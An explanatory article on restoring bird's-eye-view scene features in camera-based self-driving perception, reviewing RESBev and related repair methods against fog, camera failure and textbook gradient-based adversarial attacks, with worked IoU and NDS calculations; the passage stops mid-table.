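# Restoring clean scene features from corrupted sensor streams with latent world models in autonomous driving

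## How cameras become a top-down scene map, and what corrupts it

Bird's-eye-view (BEV) perception turns the images from a self-driving car's cameras into a top-down map of its surroundings. The planner, which chooses the car's path, uses this map because distances and free space are much easier to read from above than from several separate images. The map depends entirely on the camera images, so fog, darkness, a dead camera or a deliberately altered image can make vehicles vanish from it or appear in the wrong place.

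One remedy uses a network to predict what the system's internal description of the scene should be now, given the previous description and how the car has moved since. The system then uses this prediction to repair the description it produced from the damaged images. Little has been published on this idea. The main example is *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which attached such a repair module to several existing perception models.

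### From six images to one grid

RESBev builds on the Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS) pipeline, which *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) introduced. For example, a car approaching a parked van might capture one image from each of its six cameras at the moment the van is 12 metres ahead.

In the "lift" stage, a neural network processes each image on its own. For every pixel it outputs a context vector **c**, a list of learned numbers describing what the pixel shows, and a probability distribution α over how far away that thing is. It needs the distribution because a single image does not settle depth: a small object nearby and a large one far off can fill the same pixels. LSS considers distances between 4 and 45 metres in steps of one metre, and at each candidate distance *d* along the line of sight it places a scaled copy of the context vector:

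$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d\,\mathbf{c}$$

Suppose the network assigns a pixel on the van's rear door a 70% probability of being 12 metres away, 20% of being 13 metres away and 10% of being 11 metres away. The point at 12 metres then carries 0.7**c**, the point at 13 metres carries 0.2**c** and the point at 11 metres carries 0.1**c**. The method needs no depth sensor in training or in use.

The "splat" stage moves all these points into one shared frame, using each camera's position on the car, direction and lens projection to compute where every point lies relative to the car. Philion and Fidler use a flat grid of 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre by half a metre, reaching 50 metres from the car in each direction. The stage assigns each point to the column above its nearest cell, then sums the vectors in each column. The result is the BEV features, a top-down grid around the car in which each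 cell holds a vector of learned numbers describing that patch of the scene. The van's rear door now sits about 24 cells ahead of the centre, and a van that straddles two camera views ends up as one object.

A second network then processes the grid, and a task head turns each cell's vector into an output, such as the probability that a vehicle occupies the cell. Zhuo and colleagues call this last stage "shoot". In the original paper, Philion and Fidler used the word only for projecting 1,000 template trajectories onto a cost map and choosing the one with the lowest cost. Here it means the task output in general.

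Depth errors put image features in the wrong cells. If fog flattens the depth distribution, the van's features smear along the line of sight across dozens of cells. If the distribution stays sharp but peaks at the wrong distance, the van appears in the wrong place. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives this sensitivity to depth as a reason for building the grid in the opposite direction, starting from the cells. Each cell has a learned query. The model projects a column of points above the cell into the camera images, samples image features around the projected points, and combines them with learned weights, a mechanism known as attention.

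BEVFormer also keeps the previous grid. It shifts the old features to account for ego-motion (the car's own translation and rotation between two frames), so that each cell covers the same piece of road in both grids. A second attention step then looks up the old features with learned offsets, because other road users have also moved. Li and colleagues report that this history improves velocity estimates and helps the model find objects that are barely visible in the current images. BEV models therefore used past frames before RESBev, but BEVFormer blends old and new features and has no separate step to predict what the new ones should be.

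### The dataset and the two scores

Most of this research uses nuScenes (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019), a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, split into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Six cameras cover the full circle around the car and record 12 images per second. Human annotators labelled two frames per second, drawing 3D boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres, or 14 cells of the LSS grid, in the half second between labelled frames, so even a stationary scene looks quite different from one to the next until the system corrects for ego-motion.

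Predictions of which cells contain vehicles are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide fills 9 × 4 = 36 cells on the LSS grid. If the model marks a patch of the right size and shape but half a metre too far to the left, the overlap is 9 × 3 = 27 cells, the combined area is 36 + 36 − 27 = 45 cells, and the IoU is 27/45, or 60%. If the patch is a full metre off, the overlap falls to 18 cells, the combined area grows to 54, and the IoU is 33%.

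Philion and Fidler reported an IoU of 32.07% for vehicles on clean nuScenes images. The score combines errors from misplaced, missed and falsely detected vehicles. Its low value reflects both how strict the measure is and that the model being repaired was far from perfect even with clean input.

For 3D object detection, where a model outputs boxes instead of marked cells, the standard is the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Caesar and colleagues had a good reason not to rely on IoU there. A pedestrian has such a small footprint that a modest error in position brings the overlap to zero, and the score then cannot tell a near miss from a wild one. They count a detection as correct if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and average the resulting precision over thresholds and object classes. This gives the mean average precision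 (mAP). NDS is a weighted sum, as the survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts it, of mAP and a set of error terms. Five errors enter: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. With each of them averaged over the classes,

$$\text{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\cdot\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,\text{error}_i)\big)\Big]$$

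NDS thus gives equal weight to finding objects and describing them correctly. Multiplied by 100, it ranges from 0 to 100, and BEVFormer scored 56.9 on the nuScenes test set. NDS and IoU scores are not comparable, even when both are near 50.

### Fog, darkness and dead cameras

A natural corruption is a degradation of the sensor input that no adversary caused. nuScenes already contains some, since 19.4% of its labelled frames show rain and 11.6% were shot at night. These frames are of limited use for testing a repair method because there is no clean image of the same street at the same instant to compare with the repaired one. Researchers therefore corrupt clean images digitally. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) does this to the nuScenes validation images at three levels of severity, and Zhuo and colleagues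 adopt its protocol with seven natural corruptions.

Four of the seven corruptions imitate weather and light. Fog adds a haze of adjustable thickness and smoothness, and snow blends in blurred flakes. Bright raises the brightness until detail washes out. Dark multiplies the pixel values by a factor below one, which in Xie and colleagues' version is 0.5 at the mildest level and 0.3 at the harshest. A fifth, noise, adds random errors to the pixel values, much as a camera sensor does in poor light.

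Camera crash and frame loss are hardware failures. In a camera crash, two, four or five of the six cameras drop out, depending on severity. In frame loss, individual images go missing at random, and Xie and colleagues set the probability for each image at 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. The front and side cameras of nuScenes each see 70 degrees and the rear one sees 110, so at the highest crash level, with one camera left, the car keeps between a fifth and a third of its view.

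These are quite different problems for a repair method. A fogged image still contains the van at low contrast, so a good enough network might recover it, but a crashed camera provides no image to work from. Simulated corruptions may also be unrealistic. Haze computed over a sunny photograph, for example, may not resemble real fog, where headlights glare and drivers slow down. The large advantage of simulation is that every corrupted frame has an exact clean version to compare a repair with.

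### Three standard attacks

An adversarial attack is a small change to the input, computed to make the model fail. Xie and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which test a model's worst-case performance, from natural corruptions, which test its average performance in bad conditions.

The attacks that Zhuo and colleagues use all start from the gradient of the model's loss. The loss *L* measures how wrong the output is, and training tries to reduce it. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓ*L*, gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would increase the loss. LSS makes this gradient easy to compute because Philion and Fidler designed it to be differentiable from the map back to the camera images, so that training could adjust every stage together. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore compute the gradient for the pixels too. In the formulas below,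 *x* is the clean input (here the camera images), *y* is the correct output, and *x′* is the attacked input.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's paper *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it shifts every pixel value with a nonzero gradient up or down by the same amount ε, called the budget. Ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4, about 1.6% of the range. A red value of 130 could become anything from 126 to 134, which hardly anyone would notice. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the damage to neural networks behaving too much like linear functions: hundreds of thousands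 of tiny changes each push the output in the same bad direction, and together they change it a lot.

FGSM was built for speed, as Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and one big step is a crude way to search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\big)\Big)$$

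The clipping moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. PGD therefore stays within the same limit as FGSM and usually does more harm, but it requires one gradient calculation per step.

The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) turns the question around. Where FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most damage, C&W looks for the smallest change δ that does the job:

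$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta)$$

Here *g* is positive while the model's output is correct and zero or negative once it fails, and the constant *c* sets the weight given to causing a failure relative to keeping the change small. This original form has no ε, so an experimenter who wants to compare C&W with the other two at equal strength has to impose a limit separately.

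### What a repair has to estimate

RESBev makes its predictions with a latent world model. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes a world model as a neural network that compresses observations into a compact internal state and rolls that state forward under possible actions. "Latent" refers to this internal state, whose numbers have no assigned meaning such as "speed" or "lane". For repair, the network predicts the scene's next internal state from the previous state and the car's motion. It does not need to generate the next camera image in full detail.

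The repair problem itself can be written down compactly. Call the existing perception model the host model, and let *B* be the part of it that turns images into BEV features. At time *t* the cameras should have delivered the clean images *oₜ* but delivered corrupted ones *õₜ*. The clean features are what the host model would have computed from the uncorrupted frame, *fₜ* = *B*(*oₜ*). What the system actually has is the corrupted features *B*(*õₜ*), along with the features *f̂ₜ₋₁* from the previous frame (themselves a repair, if that frame was damaged too) and the ego-motion *aₜ₋₁* since then. The task is to find a function *R* such that

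$$\hat f_t = R\big(\hat f_{t-1},\; a_{t-1},\; B(\tilde o_t)\big) \approx f_t$$

The host model's task head then reads the reconstructed features *f̂ₜ* as if nothing had happened.

The target is the set of features the host model computes from the clean scene, which may be wrong. If the host model misses a cyclist on a sunny day, a perfect reconstruction misses the cyclist too, so the host model's score on clean input is the natural yardstick for the repair. The formula also needs a usable earlier estimate, *f̂₀*, at *t* = 1. Zhuo and colleagues start their tests on consecutive corrupted frames with clean history, but a car that sets off in thick fog has none.

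A single damaged frame gives *R* little information. When Philion and Fidler removed the front camera, LSS extrapolated the lane ahead and filled in the body of a car when only its corner was visible in a neighbouring view. Both were educated guesses based on what streets generally look like, and the affected region became fuzzier in every missing-camera experiment. A second car entirely inside the blind area would not have appeared in any other image from that instant.

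The previous frame may well have shown the van. If the van stood 12 metres ahead half a second ago and the car has since moved 7 metres forward, the van is now 5 metres ahead, whatever the fog does to the current image. Ego-motion alone determines the new position of anything stationary. For moving objects, the system also needs some idea of their speed and typical behaviour, so a learned model has an advantage over simply shifting the grid. Past frames don't help with objects that enter the scene for the first time. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a car that drives into view unexpectedly, and this is why *R* takes the corrupted features as an input.

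Past observations also become less useful as the car moves. The LSS grid is 100 metres long, so when a car drives straight ahead at 50 km/h, its grid covers entirely new ground after about 7 seconds, and anything in it must then come from new observations or guesswork. At 16 km/h, the average speed of the drives from which Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes, this takes more than 22 seconds, longer than a nuScenes scene. Slow urban driving therefore favours methods that rely on memory.

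Researchers have mostly built driving world models for purposes other than repairing corrupted perception. Feng and colleagues organise the field around generating future scenes, planning the car's behaviour, and the interaction between the two. A later survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), sorts the work into simulation, planning, data synthesis and reasoning. Neither has a category for repairing corrupted perception. According to Zhuo and colleagues, earlier driving world models served mainly for planning, pre-training or simulation, whereas their RESBev uses one to predict features for perception.

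The paper has two versions, one from March 2026 and a later revision that replaced it. The first version tests only vehicle marking on the grid, with four LSS-type host models. The revision adds 3D object detection and reports results for BEVFormer instead of FIERY, one of those four models. It also renames the predicting network from "latent dynamic world model" to "latent dynamics predictor", but the network still estimates the current clean features from previous features and ego-motion.

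## Where to repair: the image, the top-down features or the final output

A repair module could use an estimate of the clean scene to restore the camera images, correct the features that the host model extracts from each image, correct the BEV features, or clean up the final vehicle map. Every stage of the host model merges and discards information, so the choice determines what information is available to the repair.

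The raw images contain everything the cameras recorded, and they show which camera is faulty because a black frame from the rear camera doesn't affect the other five images. However, restoring an image requires plausible detail in every pixel, and the host model then discards most of that detail. The six restored images must also be consistent about where objects are. Image features are more compact and still separate for each camera, but the distance to each object is not yet determined.

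The host model creates the BEV features by merging the camera views and placing everything on the ground, which loses some information. Because LSS sums each column, a traffic light and the road beneath it end up in the same vector. Where two cameras overlap, a good view can also be mixed with a bad one, and any depth errors carry over into the features. The final output discards far more. For vehicle marking, it keeps only one probability per cell, so a value of 0.3 could come from a van half hidden by fog or from a hedge that looks a little like a van.

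### RESBev's test of three stages

Zhuo and colleagues tested where to repair by inserting their latent world model at three stages and measuring IoU on the repaired result. In the table, *C* is the number of learned values at each position, and *X* and *Y* are the grid's dimensions.

| Where the world model works | Data at that point | IoU after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image features ("lift") | *C* × image height × image width | 16.4 |
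| Task output ("shoot") | classes × *X* × *Y* | 18.7 |
| BEV features ("splat") | *C* × *X* × *Y* | 31.6 |

The gap is large, but it isn't clear which corruption was tested. The first version of the paper describes it as frame loss and the revised version describes it as noise, but both report the same three numbers. Two experiments on such different faults are unlikely to agree to the decimal at all three stages, so one of the descriptions is presumably wrong.

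It is also unclear which host model the experiment used. Zhuo and colleagues present it as an analysis of the LSS pipeline, but in their main results the complete RESBev system attached to LSS reaches only about 28.3% under either fault, and stays below 28.5% even at the mildest severity. With FIERY and GaussianLSS (a variant of LSS that models uncertainty about depth), the complete system averages 31.6% under frame loss for both hosts, and 31.7% and 31.4% respectively under noise. These results would fit the original description, although a match between rounded numbers is weak evidence.

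The comparison includes no score without repair. In the main results, frame loss lowers the score of unrepaired GaussianLSS to 14.7% and that of unrepaired SimpleBEV, another host model, to 17.7%. Repairing the image features gives 16.4%, which would be slightly better than no repair for GaussianLSS and slightly worse for SimpleBEV. The experiment supports the ranking of the three stages, but it doesn't show whether the two weaker options help, or by how much.

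### Why the BEV features might suit a prediction

Part of Zhuo and colleagues' explanation is geometric, and that part is convincing. If the car drives 7 metres straight ahead towards a parked van 12 metres away and a house 48 metres away, both move 14 cells closer on the LSS grid. In the camera image, apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the van grows by a factor of 12/5 = 2.4 and the house by only 48/41 ≈ 1.17. To predict the next image, a network needs the distance to everything in it, which a single image leaves uncertain. On the grid, the network can update the whole stationary scene with one shift and one rotation.

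They also compare features over successive corrupted frames and find that the BEV features keep their structure while the image features degrade severely. They attribute this to the top-down representation filtering out fine visual noise. Arithmetic supports part of that claim. If a cell sums 100 points with independent errors of similar size, the signal grows a hundredfold but the typical error only tenfold. But fog can push the depth estimates of many neighbouring pixels in the same direction, and those errors don't cancel.

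Stability is also a poor measure of accuracy. A dead rear camera leaves the same empty sector behind the car in every frame, so the features there are stable but wrong.

The remaining reason not to repair the output is that it has lost information. Zhuo and colleagues argue that once a corruption has caused a false prediction, the error is irreversible, because the class probabilities no longer contain the context needed to correct it. This is convincing for the current frame but less so for a system with memory. The previous vehicle map still shows where vehicles stood half a second ago, and the system can shift that map to account for ego-motion, as it can any other grid. But the map doesn't describe the vehicles, so a patch of occupied cells looks the same whether it's a parked van or a van pulling out. The features may still carry clues such as which way the van faces.

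The three scores are consistent with repair needing both good alignment and rich content. Image features have rich content but align badly, the final output aligns well but has little content, and BEV features have both. But the experiment can't separate these causes, because moving the repair changes the size of the data, its layout and the number of host layers that process the repaired data, all at once. Repairing BEV features after compressing them to one or two values per cell would have isolated the effect of content.

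### Nearly clean features can still ruin the output

Feature repairs are usually measured by mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the repaired and clean features. A low MSE doesn't guarantee a good output, because Zhuo and colleagues found that adversarial attacks can make the output collapse while leaving this error very small.

As a toy example, suppose each cell holds two features, *f₁* and *f₂*, and the task head computes the score *s* = 10*f₁* − 10*f₂*. It converts the score to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and marks a vehicle when the probability exceeds 50%, which happens when *f₁* is larger than *f₂*.

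| Case | *f₁*, *f₂* | MSE from clean | Score | Vehicle probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.52, 0.48 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Attacked | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0009 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Large but harmless change | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 60% |

The attack makes the vehicle disappear because it moves the features across the decision boundary. The other error is a hundred times larger but harmless, because it moves the features parallel to that boundary.

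This clean cell was already close to the boundary, but real feature vectors are longer, so small shifts can do more damage. With 64 features and weights of +10 or −10, shifting every feature by 0.03 in its worst direction changes the score by 64 × 0.3 = 19.2. That would overturn even a very confident detection, yet the MSE is still 0.0009. An attacker could choose these shifts deliberately, but sensor noise would produce them only by chance. If the 64 shifts had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 2.4.

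The first version also includes a plot that seems to contradict this, with features from the C&W and PGD attacks farthest from the clean cluster and features from fog close to it. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions and mainly preserves which points are neighbours. It doesn't reliably preserve distances between separate clusters, so the plot can't show that attacks cause large feature errors.

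Zhuo and colleagues conclude from the brittleness that filtering corrupted features, or averaging them with old ones, is not enough, and that a repair needs a prediction made without the current frame. The brittleness does undermine any filter that spots bad features by their distance from good ones, but it also affects their own method, because a predicted feature vector can be very close to the clean one and still fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Any repair therefore has to be judged by the task head's output.

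### Restoring the camera image

Repairs that work on the image run into the same problem with pixels. Choudhry and Das (2026), in *REVIVE*, tried to recover camera images after vandalism such as spray paint, stickers or mud on the lens. Their system works in stages:

1. A small network decides whether the image is obstructed. If it isn't, the image goes straight to the object detector.
2. Another network assigns the obstruction to one of five patterns, such as scattered spots, a central block or a band rising from the bottom edge.
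3. A segmentation network marks the obstructed pixels.
4. The system fills them in. It uses a median filter for scattered spots, and for larger areas either the image generator Stable Diffusion or pixels copied from a clean reference image.
5. A quality gate rejects the result if it makes detection worse or departs too far from the clean image.

The repairs were tested on 500 pairs of clean and artificially obstructed driving images, using YOLOv8l, an ordinary image detector without a BEV grid. Recall, the share of objects detected in the clean image that the detector still finds, was 0.588 with no repair. LaMa, a network designed to fill holes in images, raised it to 0.667. Recall was only 0.339 with Stable Diffusion, which was tested on the 400 images with larger obstructions, and 0.214 with the median filter, both well below the recall with no repair.

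Better-looking images did not reliably improve recall. Telea inpainting, a classical method that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole, raised structural similarity to the clean image from 0.727 to 0.849 (1 means identical), but recall rose only from 0.588 to 0.607. Stable Diffusion can also invent objects, and it took 8.6 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 120 metres.

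Copying pixels from a clean reference restored recall to 0.967, but the reference was the clean version of the same image, which a car with a dirty lens would not have. Choudhry and Das call this an upper bound. When they shifted the reference by 2 pixels, recall fell to 0.802, and with a 10-pixel shift it fell to 0.618, close to the recall without repair.

Ten pixels is a small shift for a camera on a moving car. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the car is approaching the van at 50 km/h, a van edge 12 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side of the camera's axis appears 83 pixels from the centre of the image. By the next nuScenes camera frame, one twelfth of a second later, the edge is 10.8 metres ahead and appears 92 pixels from the centre, a shift of 9 pixels. The real shift varies across the image, unlike the uniform one in the test, but it is a concrete case of the alignment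 problem that Zhuo and colleagues give as a reason to work outside image space.

Choosing the repair automatically lowered recall to 0.304. Adding the quality gate raised it to 0.608, slightly above the level without repair. But the gate has a similar limitation, because it compares detections with those from the clean image and so can't run on the road in this form. Choudhry and Das name a gate that works without the clean image as future work.

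### Rebuilding a missing camera's features

When a camera fails completely, neighbouring cameras still capture part of the scene it covered. *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses that overlap to rebuild the missing camera's image features before the host model converts them into a 3D description. Working on features avoids having to generate an image and then encode it.

If the rear camera is lost, the module starts with an empty feature map for that camera. It fills the left edge with features from the right edge of the neighbouring view on its left, and fills the right edge the same way from the other neighbour. For both edges, it averages features from the current and previous time steps. No other camera sees the middle, so the module fills it with learned placeholder vectors. A small transformer, a network built on attention, then turns this map into a complete set of features,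 and the host model continues as usual. The module worked best when placeholders filled 76% of the view, leaving roughly 12% on each side for features from the neighbours.

Chen and colleagues train the module by hiding the features of randomly chosen cameras and penalising the squared difference between the rebuilt and original features. They then fine-tune the complete system, mainly on detection errors, with a weight of 0.05 on the reconstruction error.

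M-BEV helps most when the rear camera is lost. Losing that camera lowered the NDS of PETRv2, a camera-based 3D detector, from 48.5 to 36.2. M-BEV raised it to 45.2 and increased mean average precision from 21.8% to 32.1%. The same repair raised the NDS of BEVStereo, another detector, only from 38.9 to 39.5, so the benefit depends heavily on the detector.

A further test separates the effect of reconstruction from that of extra training. With one random camera missing, PETRv2 scored 42.9 on average. Fine-tuning it with cameras missing, but without the reconstruction module, raised the score to 44.7, and adding the module raised it to 45.8. About 60% of the gain therefore came from fine-tuning alone. The module without fine-tuning reached only 43.2, even though it was trained to reproduce the original features. This fits the brittleness finding, since features trained to resemble the originals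 did little for detection until the system was also trained on the task.

M-BEV is still evidence that image features are a suitable place for some repairs. It was tested with different host models and a different metric from RESBev, and it reconstructs the lost view from neighbouring cameras, so it doesn't need to forecast how the view will change. It helps mostly with vehicles near the edges of the lost view, and small or distant objects in the middle remain hard to detect. Chen and colleagues also assume that all earlier frames from the failed camera are missing. If that camera was working half a second ago, this assumption discards the best available record of what was in the middle.

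### Denoising the BEV features

Another family of methods treats errors in the BEV features as noise and removes them with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, researchers mix a clean sample *x₀* with random Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, so later steps contain more noise. If ᾱₜ is 0.64, a feature value of 0.5 combined with a noise value of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. The network learns to estimate the noise. If its estimate is 0.9, the recovered feature value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575, close to the original 0.5. To produce a clean sample, the model starts from a noisy one and removes some of the estimated noise at each of several steps.

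*DiffBEV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adds a diffusion model to bird's-eye-view (BEV) perception. A second input, the condition, guides the denoising so that the result matches the current scene. Of the three conditions tested, features derived from the depth distribution worked better than the original BEV features or the sum of both. An attention step then combines the original and denoised features. It uses each cell's original features as a query to select from the denoised ones, and the task head takes the result as input.

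The denoiser remains part of the system in use. On nuScenes, Zou and colleagues report a mean IoU of 25.9% over the map and object classes, against 19.7% for LSS. The gain was smaller in 3D detection, where the NDS of the BEVDet detector rose from 38.7 to 39.8. These tests used the standard datasets, with no added corruption or attacks.

DiffBEV is trained by adding Gaussian noise to features the host model has already computed, which makes it weaker as a repair method. The denoiser learns to recover those features along with any errors in them, and only the task loss pushes the system to correct the errors. The effects of a missing camera or a wrong depth estimate also look nothing like Gaussian noise.

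When Choi, An and Min (2026) rebuilt DiffBEV for comparison in *BEV-Denoise*, it raised the mean IoU of the CVT model from 37.7% to 38.2% but lowered that of the LSS model from 33.8% to 32.7%. They had to write the diffusion part themselves from the published description, because the original code did not include it for this task. The drop for LSS may therefore come from their implementation, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the large gain in the DiffBEV paper.

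Ye, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *BEVDiffuser*, use diffusion quite differently, and their denoiser runs only during training:

1. They take BEV features from an existing model, add noise, and train a diffusion model to recover them. Its condition is the ground-truth layout, meaning the annotated category and 3D box of every object in the scene. A task loss pushes the recovered features towards correct detections.
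2. They run the trained denoiser for five steps on the existing model's features.
3. They train a new BEV model from scratch, with the usual task loss and an extra penalty for differing from the denoised features.
4. They remove the denoiser and deploy the new model, which has the same architecture and speed as the original.

The denoiser couldn't run on the road because it is conditioned on the scene's true layout, which the car is trying to find. When Ye and colleagues generated BEV features from pure noise and the true layout, with no sensor data for the scene, a standard detection head still scored an NDS of 41.1 on a small validation set. High scores for the denoised features are therefore no evidence that the denoiser can recover a scene from bad sensor data.

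The fair test of BEVDiffuser is how the new model performs once the denoiser is removed. With the smallest version of BEVFormer, NDS rose from 35.5 to 39.1. On real night scenes it rose from 18.1 to 19.5, about half the daytime score of 39.4. BEVDiffuser produces a better host model, but it adds nothing to the deployed car that responds when a camera fails. In the revised version of their paper, Zhuo and colleagues group BEVDiffuser with DiffBEV and say that diffusion methods typically add computation in use. That is true of DiffBEV but not of BEVDiffuser, because its denoiser is removed before deployment.

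Choi and colleagues' own method removes noise in a single pass. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the correct map into features and reconstructs the map from them. They then train the host to reproduce these clean features from camera images. Another network estimates the remaining difference, which the system subtracts. Training this network together with the map decoder, using errors in both the features and the final map, worked better than training one after the other.

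The effect depended on the host and the kind of object. Mean IoU rose from 37.7% to 41.5% with CVT and from 33.8% to 34.3% with LSS, but fell from 45.5% to 44.0% with BEVFormer. The denoiser helped with drivable areas and lane dividers, whose shapes follow regular patterns. It was ineffective for vehicles and pedestrians, so Choi and colleagues switched it off for those two classes. They attribute the failure to the essentially random positions and headings of road users on the map. A network trained on road layouts can continue a kerb through a gap in the features, but it needs another view of the same spot, or an earlier one, to determine whether a van is parked there.

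## Predicting the current features from the past

RESBev uses the BEV features from the previous frame and the car's motion to estimate what the current features should be. This step doesn't use the current camera images, so fog, a dead camera or an attack in the current frame can't affect the estimate. A later step combines this estimate, called the predicted prior, with the features from the corrupted frame.

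### From grid to tokens and back

Zhuo and colleagues compute the predicted prior *pₜ* as

$$p_t = D\Big(T\big([\,E_{\text{vis}}(\hat f_{t-1})\,;\;E_{\text{act}}(a_{t-1})\,]\big)\Big)$$

As before, *f̂ₜ₋₁* stands for the reconstructed features of the previous frame and *aₜ₋₁* for the ego-motion since then. The square brackets join two lists into one. The calculation has four steps:

1. The visual encoder *E*vis compresses the grid of 200 × 200 cells to 25 × 25 positions, with 256 numbers at each. These 625 vectors are called tokens.
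2. The action encoder *E*act turns the ego-motion, a vector of 15 numbers that describes translation and rotation, into one more token of 256 numbers.
3. A transformer *T* with four blocks takes all 626 tokens and outputs 625 tokens that describe the scene now.
4. The decoder *D* arranges these tokens as a 25 × 25 grid, enlarges it to 200 × 200 in two stages and refines the result with small convolution filters.

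The compression makes attention practical, because each block computes a weight for every pair of tokens. The 626 tokens form about 392,000 pairs, while using one token for each of the 40,000 cells would produce 1.6 billion.

Attention also has to shift the past features to account for the car's motion. With half-metre cells, each token covers 8 × 8 cells, or 4 × 4 metres. A car driving straight ahead at 10 m/s travels 5 metres in the half second between labelled nuScenes frames, so everything stationary shifts towards it by 1.25 tokens. The 4 metres of road that a token covers now were 5 metres further ahead in the previous frame, with 3 metres in the next token ahead and 1 metre in the token after that. The transformer has to combine the right part of each.

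Moving every token by one position would place every object a metre too far away. For a parked car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide that faces along the road, this error alone would reduce the IoU to about 64%. Turning makes the task harder because the shift then depends on distance. If the ego vehicle turns by 10 degrees between frames, an object 40 metres away moves about 7 metres across the grid, while one 5 metres away moves less than a metre.

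BEVFormer calculates exactly how far each part of the scene moves for a given ego-motion and shifts the old grid to match before combining it with anything else. RESBev's formula has no such step, so its network apparently has to learn these shifts from examples.

The compression may lose some detail. Each token has 256 numbers for 64 cells, an average of four per cell. If the host model stores 64 numbers in each cell, this is a sixteenfold reduction. Neighbouring cells have much in common, and 256 numbers are plenty to describe the outline of a car. They leave less capacity for small features, such as a pedestrian, who fills about one of the 64 cells, or a narrow gap between two parked vans.

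Blurred edges also lower IoU substantially. If the prediction places a car of 9 × 4 cells correctly but adds a border one cell wide, it marks 11 × 6 = 66 cells instead of 36, and the IoU drops to 36/66, or about 55%.

In the first version of their paper, Zhuo and colleagues passed the prediction directly to the task head of four host models, without consulting the current frame:

| Host model | Clean IoU (%) | IoU from prediction alone (%) | Share of clean score |
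|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.03 | 26.67 | 81% |
| GaussianLSS | 42.80 | 29.16 | 68% |
| SimpleBEV | 55.70 | 30.11 | 54% |
| FIERY | 57.60 | 29.79 | 52% |

The clean scores span almost 25 points but the predicted ones less than 4, so a much better host model barely improves the prediction. Something in the prediction step seems to limit the score to about 30%. The cause could be detail lost in the tokens, or moving vehicles whose new positions are hard to infer from one earlier frame. Either would affect all four hosts, and these scores aren't enough to tell the two apart.

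### Predicting instead of aggregating

Most perception systems that use past frames aggregate them, which means that they mix the old features with the current ones. Han, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Recurrent Long-term Temporal Fusion for Multi-view 3D Perception*, built a simple system of this kind called VideoBEV. It stores a single memory grid *H* and updates it with the current features *Bₜ* at every frame:

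$$H_t = W_{\text{mem}} * \operatorname{shift}(H_{t-1}) + W_{\text{cur}} * B_t$$

The shift aligns the old memory with the car's new position, the asterisk stands for convolution, and the two *W* terms are learned filters. This is recurrent fusion, because each memory is built from the last one. On clean data, adding it to a single-frame detector raised the vehicle IoU from 46.0% to 48.6%. The computation per frame stays the same however long the history is.

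However, a corrupted frame passes through the same filter *W*cur as a clean one. Suppose for simplicity that the filters multiply the memory by 0.6 and the current features by 0.4. A single corrupted frame then supplies 40% of the new memory, 24% one frame later and 14% the frame after that. If the corruption continues for five frames, 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the memory comes from corrupted frames. Learned filters can be more selective than two constants, but they don't change when the input gets worse.

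Attention can change its weights from frame to frame, but Zhuo and colleagues argue that after an adversarial attack it still can't identify which features to exclude, because the errors are so small. In the earlier toy example, the attack lowered the vehicle score from 0.4 to −0.2. If a system gives the clean past features a weight of *w* and the attacked features a weight of 1 − *w*, the score is 0.4*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*), and the vehicle stays on the map only if *w* is above one third. If a stronger attack lowers the score to −2, *w* has to exceed five sixths. A prediction made only from past features sets *w* to 1 by design.

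This argument is weaker for hardware failures, because the features from a dead camera look nothing like clean ones, so attention has a better chance of learning to ignore them.

Zhuo and colleagues compared the approaches directly. The revised version of their paper gives these results:

| Method | Frames used | IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | Current corrupted frame | 15.53 |
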